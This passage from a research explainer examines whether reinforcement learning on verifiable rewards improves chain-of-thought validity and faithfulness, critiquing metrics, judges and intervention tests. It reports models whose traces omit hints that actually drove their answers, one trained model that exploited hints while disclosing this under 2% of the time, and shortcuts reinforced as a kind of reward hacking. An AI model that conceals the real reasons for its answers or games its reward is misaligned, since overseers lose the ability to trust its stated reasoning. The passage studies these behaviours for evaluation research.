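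The weakness is that β averages over all kinds of flawed trace. Suppose a quarter of the flawed traces use a shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the rest reach the right answer only 13.3% of the time. The average for flawed traces is still 30%, so the theorem's condition holds and the mean reward is unchanged.

| Kind of trace | Share of all traces | Right answers | Average advantage |
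|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
| Flawed, using the shortcut | 20% | 80% | +0.77 |
| Flawed in other ways | 60% | 13.3% | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces the shortcut almost as strongly as sound reasoning, because any response that scores above the group's mean reward of 0.42 gets a positive advantage. It starts to discourage the shortcut only when the model's accuracy on the problem exceeds 80%.

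A shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time has an advantage of +1.07 if the other flawed traces do badly enough to keep the average at 30%, so it grows faster than sound reasoning. As it displaces the other flawed traces, β rises from 0.3 towards 0.95 and eventually overtakes α. Training can therefore make the theorem's condition false even if it was true at the start. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but they acknowledge that the condition may not always hold and that RLVR may then reinforce incorrect traces.

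There is evidence for both outcomes. In the example, 57% of the right answers come from flawed traces. *FAPO* (2025) reports a share of 20% to 40% before training in the models it examined, and the share fell considerably during training but did not disappear. Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and found that the share of right answers whose traces the judge approved rose from the first steps. However, by step 180 the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, while the judge still rejected a substantial fraction of the traces.

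Alam and Rastogi (2025) report a clearer case of a reinforced shortcut in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzles in which the model must pick items from a list and say how many it picked. Each puzzle has exactly one best selection, so a program can check the selection as well as the count. In the main experiment, they rewarded only the count.

In the first puzzle, the model must fit as many activities as possible into a schedule without overlaps. The starting model's pass@k on the number of activities approached 100%, because that number is never more than 16 and a model with enough attempts will find it. But in 256 attempts, it found the exact selection on only 14% of problems, compared with 64% for the trained model. Here the stricter measure shows a large gain that pass@k on the number alone would hide, as Wen and colleagues argue.

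The second puzzle asks for the longest sequence of rising numbers in a list. The trained model's most common answers became more accurate, but its exact selections remained poor. It also stopped writing a reasoning trace after a few updates. Alam and Rastogi found that simple features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise, explained about 74% of the variation in the trained model's counts and none of the variation in the starting model's. The trained model had apparently learned through RLVR to estimate the count without finding the sequence.

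### Coherent traces among the right answers

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* takes a more cautious approach and doesn't claim to measure validity. Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and looked for four kinds of error in its traces:

- A false premise misreads the problem or assumes something it doesn't say.
- A false rule applies the wrong operation or omits a necessary step.
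- A calculator error is a mistake in arithmetic.
- A format error leaves the final answer outside the required box.

GPT-4o translated each trace into formal logic and labelled the errors. A trace counted as coherent if it had no errors and its final answer was right. When there were several attempts at a problem, the problem counted if at least one trace was coherent.

After training, about 85% of the problems that only the trained model solved had a coherent trace. Among problems that both versions solved, 96% did, up from before training. The 85% figure can't show that coherence improved, because the starting model got all of those problems wrong and so scored 0% by definition. The 96% figure allows a fairer comparison, but it covers only problems that the starting model could already solve.

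Both figures depend on a judge, GPT-4o, that was 57.8% accurate on a set of traces labelled by people. That set had 25 examples of each error and 100 traces without errors, so a judge that never reported an error would have been right half the time. GPT-4o was also instructed not to flag an error when in doubt, which tends to raise coherence scores. The direction of the change may be real, but the percentages are not very reliable.

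Scoring only right answers causes a further problem, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems before and after training.

| | Right answers | Right answers with sound traces | Sound share of right answers | Sound solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 32 | 80% | 32 |
| After training | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45 |

The model now solves 13 more problems soundly, but the sound share falls by 5 points, so reporting only the share would make its reasoning look worse. It may not have become worse at any problem. If the original 40 answers are unchanged, 13 of the 20 new ones have sound traces, a share of 65%, and these harder problems bring down the average. Conversely, a model that stops solving its hardest problems may have a higher sound share because only the easier ones remain.

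CoT-Pass@K avoids this problem by reporting sound solutions as a share of all problems. To learn whether traces improved on the same material, a researcher can also compare the two versions' traces on the problems both solved. In this example, the share of all problems with sound solutions rises from 32% to 45%, but the result for the problems both versions solved may not change at all.

### One name for two measures

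Researchers may use the stricter score's name for a score that doesn't check the steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report "CoT-Pass@1" for several versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but they use the term for ordinary final-answer accuracy, meaning whether one sampled trace leads to a right final answer. They measured the validity of the traces separately, on 45 GSM8K problems.

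| What the training rewarded | "CoT-Pass@1" (final-answer accuracy) | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 33% | 56% |
| Final answer | 54% | 40% |
| Steps that match a reference solution | 64% | 22% |
| Both, with 90% of the weight on steps | 61% | 60% |

The model in the third row solved at most 22% of the 45 problems with validity scores by correct steps, because no more than that had valid traces. A reader who knows the term from Wen and colleagues would take the row to mean that the model solved 64% of the problems that way. According to the paper's summary, rewarding only steps produced traces with higher step validity, but in the paper's own table the model trained that way has the lowest validity. Its drop from 25 valid traces to 10 is too large to attribute to chance, but the drop to 18 with the answer-only reward could be chance.

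The reward for steps was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. It didn't check whether the steps formed an argument, and GPT-4o found many contradictions in the resulting long traces. A reward based on a rubric for the whole solution worked better in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. It reduced "miracle steps", where a trace jumps to a correct result without deriving it, from 175 to 50, and cases where the model ignored the conditions for using an operation from 232 to 113.

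### How training changes the range of solutions

Pass@k shows whether a model can find a right answer but not how many different ways it can find one. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 solutions per problem and grouped those with similar text. They tested starting models and models trained by RLVR, by SFT on a stronger model's traces, or by that SFT and then RLVR. The table gives the average number of groups per problem.

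| Model | AIME 2024, right answers | AIME 2024, wrong answers | HumanEval (programming), right answers | HumanEval, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| RLVR | 3.3 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 22.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

RLVR reduced the variety of wrong solutions and, in most cases, of right ones too. SFT greatly increased the variety of right solutions. This fits the finding that starting models catch up with RLVR-trained ones at large k, while SFT on a stronger model's traces raises scores at every k. Matsutani and colleagues see these results as a reason to use SFT before RLVR.

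The results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the paper's term "reasoning trajectories" suggests. "Correct" here means only that the final answer was right. The grouping compares strings of characters, so two versions of the same method can fall into different groups if their wording differs, and training that made the wording more uniform would alone reduce the number of groups. Fewer wrong attempts also form fewer groups. The models came from different laboratories and had different training data, so differences between them may not come only from the choice of RLVR or SFT.

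The researchers also grouped sentences by meaning and traced how solutions moved between the groups. After RLVR, solutions relied more heavily on a few kinds of sentence. Frequency fell about 2.5 times as steeply as before training from the most common kinds to the rarer ones, while after SFT it fell about a third as steeply as before. This analysis depends less on exact wording, but it doesn't check whether the sentences are true.

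### Choosing among traces with the same answer

If two solutions both reach the right answer, a difference in their grades can't come from accuracy. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, relied on this in a blinded comparison. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, kept those with right answers, and tested two automatic ways of choosing one. Self-Certainty picks the solution in which the model was most confident about each next token. UID-Conj prefers solutions in which the model's uncertainty varies widely overall but changes smoothly from one part to the next.

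The judge, GPT-6 Luna, received the problem and one solution at a time, without the answer key, the model's name or the selection method. It scored each solution from 1 to 5 for validity, adequate justification, consistency and relevance. Against a randomly chosen right solution, Self-Certainty's choice won more often than it lost, by 13.2 percentage points for the smaller model and 11.7 for the larger. UID-Conj's choice lost more often than it won, by 7.7 and 0.5 points respectively. More than half of all comparisons were ties.

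Traces with equally correct answers can therefore differ in ways that a judge detects, and a model's own confidence gives some information about the difference. But Gwak and Ritter did not check the judge's assessments against human ones. Both models also stayed fixed during the comparison, so the results aren't evidence that training improved anything.

They then used the same two preferences to train the smaller model by SFT on right solutions to older AIME problems, giving more weight to the preferred traces. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 27.6% with equal weights, 28.1% with Self-Certainty and 29.5% with UID-Conj, whose choices the judge had rated lower. These results show that higher accuracy after training on selected traces isn't evidence that those traces were better reasoned. They don't prove that worse traces teach better, because the two experiments used different sets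 of solutions.

### Where a program can check the steps

Some tasks don't need a judge, because every step has an exact meaning. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so a fluent style can't affect the result. If a trained model produces more accepted proofs of the same statements with the same number of attempts, it has become better at producing valid proofs.

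However, the program checks only the formal proof. A model may write pages of ordinary English first, and those can contain errors that the proof avoids. For example, a proof assistant can confirm by direct calculation that 16/64 equals 1/4, even if the model's English reasoning got 1/4 by wrongly striking out the sixes. Someone also has to translate the problem into formal language, and a correct proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't solve the original problem.

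Puzzles allow a similar check. In Rush Hour, a simulator can confirm that every move is legal and that the last one frees the car. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) applies the idea to artificial logic problems, counting a solution only if a program finds that both the trace and the answer match stored ones. It reports gains at one attempt and at 128 attempts separately, so its results can address Yue and colleagues' question without relying on a language model's judgment. However, a strict match may reject valid reasoning that differs from the stored trace, and success on artificial problems may not carry over to ordinary mathematics.

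Even an exact check of the steps does not show whether they led to the answer. Sorting the activities is the first step of the standard method for the scheduling problem Alam and Rastogi studied, and they found that their trained models often began with a list that looked sorted. The models rewarded for exact selections got the order fully correct only about 2% of the time, yet they found the exact schedule within 256 attempts on about 60% of problems. Samineni and colleagues cite similar results for mazes, where a program can verify the whole trace. After SFT, whether a model's trace was valid did not correlate with whether its answer was right.

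## Testing whether the model uses its written reasoning

Traces A and D have the same words, so researchers can only tell them apart by changing the trace and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Cutting, corrupting and resampling

The simplest intervention is to cut the trace short and ask for the answer immediately. If Trace A stops after "16 ÷ 16 = 1", a model that relies on the trace doesn't yet have a denominator and should be less sure of 1/4. Researchers can also plant an error, such as changing the next step to "64 ÷ 16 = 8", which should make such a model answer 1/8. They can also delete or reword a single step, or resample it by having the model rewrite the trace from that step many times and comparing the answers.

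A changed answer shows that the model used the altered text, even if that text is unsound, like Trace B. But a model that still answers 1/4 after a planted error may have either ignored the trace or corrected the error.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed several of these tests and ran them on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They used eight multiple-choice benchmarks and sampled 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each trace short after each sentence in turn. In another, they had a different model insert a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. The scores below summarise how often the answer changed across all positions, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

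| Benchmark | Cutting the trace | Planting a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

One AQuA question required the model to take 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers planted a mistake in the written reasoning by changing 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6% and chose the option 4.67%, so it clearly used the altered number. On ARC Easy, the written reasoning hardly affected the answers, and the model was nearly always right without it.

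The LogiQA row shows that a model's answers can depend causally on the trace without becoming much more accurate. The answers depended on the trace more on LogiQA than on any other benchmark except AQuA, but the trace raised accuracy by only one point.

Two further tests were about why traces help. Putting a string of dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, so extra computing steps alone did not help this model. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the benefit came from the trace's content rather than its phrasing.

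Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer with a full trace differed from the answer with none. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its trace more than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models grew and rose as the problems became harder. This complicates any study of training, because training can reduce causal use of the trace by making the model capable enough to solve some problems without one.

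### A score for causal use and one for sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned the cutting test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let y be the model's answer and T the number of tokens in the trace. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to y after reading only the first k tokens, so that p_T is the probability after the full trace. Then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

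JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, y and anything else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

The table works this out for Trace A with invented probabilities, treating each phrase as one token to keep the sum short.

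| The trace up to and including | Probability of 1/4 | JS |
|---|---|---|
| "16 divides both numbers." | 0.2 | 0.610 |
| "16 ÷ 16 = 1" | 0.3 | 0.493 |
| "and 64 ÷ 16 = 4," | 0.9 | 0.052 |
| "so the answer is 1/4." | 1.0 | 0 |

For the first row, JS = H(0.6) − H(0.2)/2 = 0.971 − 0.361 = 0.610. CIR is the average of the four values, 0.29. In Trace D, the probability is the same after every phrase, so CIR is 0.

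A change of style can move this score even when the model uses the division in the same way. Suppose the model adds four introductory phrases that restate the problem and leave the answer's probability at 0.2. CIR rises to (5 × 0.610 + 0.493 + 0.052)/8 = 0.45. If it instead adds four phrases of double-checking after the answer, CIR falls to 1.155/8 = 0.14. A researcher can guard against this by also reporting how much the answer's probability changes between no trace and the full trace, which doesn't depend on where the extra phrases are.

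Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) formalises the test with a second model. Let q be the question, t′ the trace with the answer deleted, and v the second model's reply:

SR = 1 if v(q, t′) = v(t′), and 0 otherwise.

### What RLVR did to the two scores

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles on subjects such as geometry, ciphers and matrices, with 20,000 examples per task. They rewarded only the final answer and used GPT-4o-mini as the second model for SR. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

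Each score fell on nearly half of the tasks, so rewarding answers had no consistent effect on either. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not clearly with gains in CIR (0.17, which could be chance).

Some traces almost disappeared. On matrix problems, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. The researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B on the same tasks, and by the end of its training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

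The most convincing experiment compares accuracy, which does not depend on either score. The researchers trained a second set of models on the same tasks to answer directly, without writing a trace. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the models trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 percentage points more accurate. Learning to write a trace therefore brought no advantage where both scores were low, which is evidence that the scores correctly identified the tasks on which traces were useful.

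These findings do not hold for every kind of problem. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy is below the 50-point threshold from the puzzles, so that threshold is not a general rule. Yu and colleagues suggest that RLVR improves the trace when a model needs better intermediate reasoning to succeed.

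However, their own example of an improved trace is unsound. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The triangle's area, ½ × 6 × 1.5, is also 4.5, so the model reached the right answer by coincidence. A model can rely heavily on such a trace, and a reader can recover the answer from it, even though the argument is invalid.

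### Making the trace matter

To see whether better examples would help, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. They collected traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, by asking it to explain each solution as if teaching a student. Before RLVR, they used SFT to train their model on these traces, without the final answers.

| Expert traces | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
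|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of traces. Even two traces raised both scores. Two examples can't teach a model much about a task, so they probably worked by getting it to write down intermediate results, which RLVR could then reinforce.

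The researchers also tried adding one of the scores to the usual reward for the answer, r, making the reward r + α × SR or r + β × CIR. With α and β set to 1, both CIR and SR rose and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A stricter version of SR, which also deletes paraphrases of the question, still improved. The stricter version is useful because the model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, which would give the second model the question both times.

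The stricter check doesn't cover CIR, which a model can raise by delaying the useful part of its trace. A score is also weaker evidence once it becomes part of the reward, because training may raise it in ways the designers did not intend. Neither reward requires the reasoning to be valid. In one task, the model must find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The model rewarded for CIR wrote two lists of unexplained numbers, beginning with 992 and 845, and answered 557. The model rewarded for SR quoted the string 11111000000, calculated that either alternating pattern would need ten swaps, and answered −1, although three swaps are enough.

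### When correcting an error counts as unfaithful

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used planted errors on a much larger scale. The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each item, o3 wrote a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers recorded a model's normal response, then put the flawed argument at the start of its reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They also used o3 to judge which answer each part of the response supported.

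A model counts as faithful on an item only if three conditions hold:

1. Its normal response is consistent, so the reasoning and the answer agree or the model explains why it changed its mind.
2. Its response after the planted argument is consistent in the same sense, including any departure from that argument.
3. The new reasoning or the new answer reaches a different conclusion from the original one.

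The test uses only items where the planted argument contradicts the model's original reasoning. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful.

Suppose a model originally simplified 16/64 to 1/4, and the planted argument leads to 1/8. The definition has a surprising consequence.

| The model's response to the planted argument | Consistent? | Different from the original? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
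| Follows it and answers 1/8 | yes | yes | faithful |
| Points out the mistake and answers 1/4 | yes | no | unfaithful |
| Answers 1/4 without mentioning the mistake | no | no | unfaithful |

A model that finds the planted flaw, explains it and keeps its right answer is therefore unfaithful by this definition. In one example from the paper, a planted argument gave 16 as the shortest distance in a geometry problem. The model noticed that 16 was the square of the distance and returned to its original answer of 4, which fails the third condition under the formulas. The paper also includes an open self-correction on a law question and labels it faithful. Under the formulas, that label is correct only if the model's final conclusion differed from its original one, which is hardly possible on items with only two positions.

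In the second row of the table, the model read the written argument closely enough to find the error in it. In the third row, however, the written argument leads to 1/8 but the model answered 1/4, so something other than that argument produced the answer.

Han and colleagues' main result about training comes from comparing versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families. Adding RLVR after SFT lowered the share of faithful results from 60.05% to 46.32% in MiMo-7B and from 61.38% to 50.93% in Olmo-3-7B. RLVR without SFT barely changed MiMo-7B's share, from 59.33% to 58.74%.

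Han and colleagues interpret the drops as damage to faithfulness, but a model that had become better at catching errors would also score lower. The third condition accounts for 69% of the unfaithful results in the MiMo version with both kinds of training, compared with 38% in the version with RLVR alone. A result that fails only this condition must be an open correction, because an unexplained return to the original answer would also fail the second condition. These percentages may include some silent corrections, so they don't show how much of the drop is damage to faithfulness. Measuring that would require separate counts for the three rows of the table, before and after RLVR.

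The quality of the planted arguments may also affect the scores. Human reviewers accepted only 13 of 20 sampled arguments in code and 15 of 20 in mathematics, but at least 19 of 20 in every other area. Code and mathematics also had the lowest average faithfulness, at 24% and 28%. Models may have found the errors in those arguments easier to spot.

### Testing one step at a time

Cutting a trace short shows when the model settles on its answer, but not which steps it used. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore scored individual sentences. They altered a sentence by shifting its numbers by up to 3, or deleted it if it contained none. They then made the model answer immediately after that sentence, and recorded how much the alteration had changed the probability of the model's final answer. Call this change N when the earlier sentences are intact, and S when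 the numbers in the earlier sentences are altered too. The True-Thinking Score is

TTS = (|N| + |S|)/2.

The second measurement accounts for some redundancy. Suppose a trace derives x = 7 twice, by different routes. Altering the second derivation may change the probability by only 0.01, because the first still supports 7. If the researchers also corrupt the first derivation, the same alteration might change the probability by 0.61. The score is the average of the two changes, 0.31, so the second derivation counts as useful even though the model did not need it.

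On MATH problems, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's sentences and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Many of these were calculations, and some were checks. In one check of a trigonometric simplification, altering the numbers changed the probability of the answer by less than one in 100 billion.

The method probably underestimates how much early steps matter. If the first sentence of a long solution sets up the equation, the model may give the eventual answer a probability of 2% right after it, whether or not someone has altered the sentence. The sentence then scores zero, even if everything that follows depends on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways. They also found that later sentences tend to score higher, but this weakness alone could produce that pattern.

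They then removed the lowest-scoring half of the sentences and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy barely fell, whereas removing high-scoring sentences quickly reduced it. This doesn't show that the removed sentences were useless when the model wrote them, since later sentences may repeat their results. Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of the shortened traces gave stronger evidence that the model could do without much of its usual text. On MATH, its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but these figures give a reduction of one third.

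Zhao and colleagues studied cases in which a model wrote a correct check but ignored it and followed an earlier error to a wrong answer. They added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it processed the check, and it then answered correctly in up to about 51% of these cases. The text of the check was the same with and without the added pattern, so the improvement came from how the model used it.

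Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On GSM8K, a deletion changed the answer 4.8% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, but 87.5% for o4-mini and 91% to 93% for two DeepSeek-R1 models. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps, which is the opposite of what Han and colleagues found.

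Failed replies may explain part of this contrast. In a related test, the models had to classify a film review as positive or negative with just one sentence of their own reasoning. o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would have matched it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that it often gave no valid answer. If the scoring counts a missing answer as a changed one, these failures would also inflate the measured effect of deleting a sentence.

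### Decorative text, easy problems and redundant steps

Low causal use has at least three possible explanations, which predict different results. The trace may be decorative, with no effect on the answer. The problem may be easy enough for the model to solve without a trace. Or the steps may be redundant, so that the model needs some of them but no particular one.

| Explanation | Delete one step | Remove the whole trace | Use harder problems of the same type |
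|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative text | No change | No change | Still no dependence on the trace |
| Easy problem | No change | No change | The answer starts to depend on the trace |
| Redundant steps | No change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy without a trace falls further |

Deleting one step can't distinguish a redundant trace from a decorative one, so a low score on that test doesn't by itself show that a trace is decorative. The pruning experiments are better evidence that traces contain redundant steps than the results for Kimi-K2.5, which also seem to show redundancy. Deleting a sentence changed that model's GSM8K answers only 1.4% of the time, but its accuracy was 96% with written steps and 2% without. However, when Basu and Chakraborty asked it to classify reviews without written steps, it was right 3% of the time on a task with two options. This is far below what guessing would achieve,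 which suggests that the prompts failed to get valid answers from the model.

There is also good evidence for the second explanation. Dependence on the trace rose as the addition problems were made harder. Basu and Chakraborty found something similar with artificial reviews. For three models, deleting a step changed 3% to 18% of answers when a review contained a single cue, and 28% to 35% when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". But easy problems can't account for everything, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had an average TTS of only about 0.03 on the much harder AIME problems.

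For the eight puzzles in the expert-trace experiment, the best explanation is that the model's original traces didn't help it reach its answers. On tasks of this kind, models trained to answer directly did about as well as models that wrote a trace first. The puzzles weren't easy for the model, since its accuracy levelled off at about 30%. Written reasoning could have helped, because accuracy rose well above that level after training on expert traces. In this case, a paper could report that RLVR made the model more accurate, but not that it did so by improving the written reasoning.

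### Are traces reasoning at all?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to call these texts reasoning. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports the views of Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. Both accept that models that write traces perform better.

Kambhampati calls reasoning traces "mumblings". His working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace helps the model retrieve a plausible answer, much as muttering can jog a person's memory, and it matters little whether the words form an argument. He also doubts that a model would describe a solution step by step before giving it, because that is harder than guessing the answer. His group has found that models can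 learn from incorrect or irrelevant traces without losing accuracy.

Mitchell makes three narrower points: traces improve results, they don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and much of their text can be removed. For the third, Quanta Magazine cites Zhao and colleagues' finding that 30% to 60% of steps had minimal causal effect. That range comes from different models on one set of mathematics problems, and the likely bias against early steps applies to it.

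The interventions support Mitchell's points better than the strongest form of Kambhampati's. If the written steps only helped the model retrieve something memorized, a small change to one number should rarely affect the answer. On AQuA, planted mistakes often changed the answer, and in the example above the model calculated with the altered percentage. But a model can carry a number forward without having learned a general method, and whether it has learned one is a question of robustness. The interventions therefore don't refute Kambhampati's broader claim that models mostly imitate the steps in their training data.

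Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, says that the company's model reasons like a human. He attributes earlier negative results from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The critics Quanta Magazine interviewed agree that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest systems. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces. Han and colleagues tried to work around a related restriction by presenting the planted argument as an earlier message in a conversation, but the models often treated it as someone else's reasoning. For now, only the developers can cut, corrupt or resample the traces of the strongest models.

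## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An answer can depend on the trace and also on something the trace omits. Suppose someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is 1/8" to the fraction problem, and the model then writes a plausible derivation of 1/8. Changing a number in that derivation might well change the answer, so the trace would pass a test of causal use. But a reader of the trace wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer. To find such omissions, researchers change the question instead of editing the trace.

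### Adding a hint

The researcher asks a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful trace would mention it. The usual score is

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer with a trace that acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

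If 200 of 1,000 answers change when a hint is added, and 60 of those 200 traces acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 30%. Some of the answers may have changed by chance, because many models give different answers when they get the same question twice. If 20 of the 200 would have changed without the hint, a model that acknowledged the hint every time it used it would score only 90%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically influenced the models' answers but were not mentioned in the traces.

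The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, they used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace was not evidence of disclosure. During reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers, the rate of acknowledgement rose modestly and then levelled off. When the training allowed a model to earn reward by exploiting hints, the model used them more, but its traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

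Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young concludes that a model's family and training method predict its rate better than its size does. But the models come from nine developers and also differ in data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

The rates also depend on which text the researcher checks. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their output. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the trace contains.

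### Three classifiers, three results

A person or program has to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search and then has a panel of three language models vote on the traces without a match, so it counts every acknowledgement the first finds and may find more. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

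| Model | Pattern search | Pattern search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of classifier can reverse a ranking. Qwen3.5-27B is first of the 12 models according to the panel method and seventh according to Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. (The 74.4% for the pattern search is less certain than the other totals, because the paper's breakdown by kind of hint averages about 82% for the same search.)

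The panel method and Claude disagreed most about sycophancy hints, in which someone such as a professor suggests an answer. Of 2,034 such cases, both accepted 1,095 and both rejected 54. The panel method alone accepted 883, and Claude alone accepted 2. They agreed on 56.5% of cases, when chance would produce 53.7%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.06. The highest kappa for any kind of hint was 0.42. Almost every disagreement goes in the same direction, so the low kappa reflects different standards rather than the haphazard verdicts that a kappa near zero usually suggests.

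In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude rejects it, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason and the professor's view as a coincidence. Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's standard comes closer to testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones, since the model had chosen a different answer without the hint. But Claude could also be lenient, as when it accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of a hint in the question's metadata. Young had no human labels, so the error rates of all three classifiers are unknown.

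This matters for claims about training because a change in phrasing can change how often the classifier is wrong, as it can with LLM judges of reasoning. If training teaches the model to mention the professor in passing, and the classifier counts such mentions as giving the real reason, the measured rate will rise even though no more traces give the real reason than before.

The panel method and Claude differ by 12.9 points overall, so an 8-point gain would establish little by itself. It would mean more if the classifier made the same errors on the model before and after training, but researchers can't assume this even for closely related models. The panel method gave OLMo-3-7B a rate 23.3 points higher than Claude did, and gave OLMo-3.1-32B a rate 9.1 points lower. To show that the errors were the same, people would need to label a random sample of traces from before and after training.

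### Where the hint comes from

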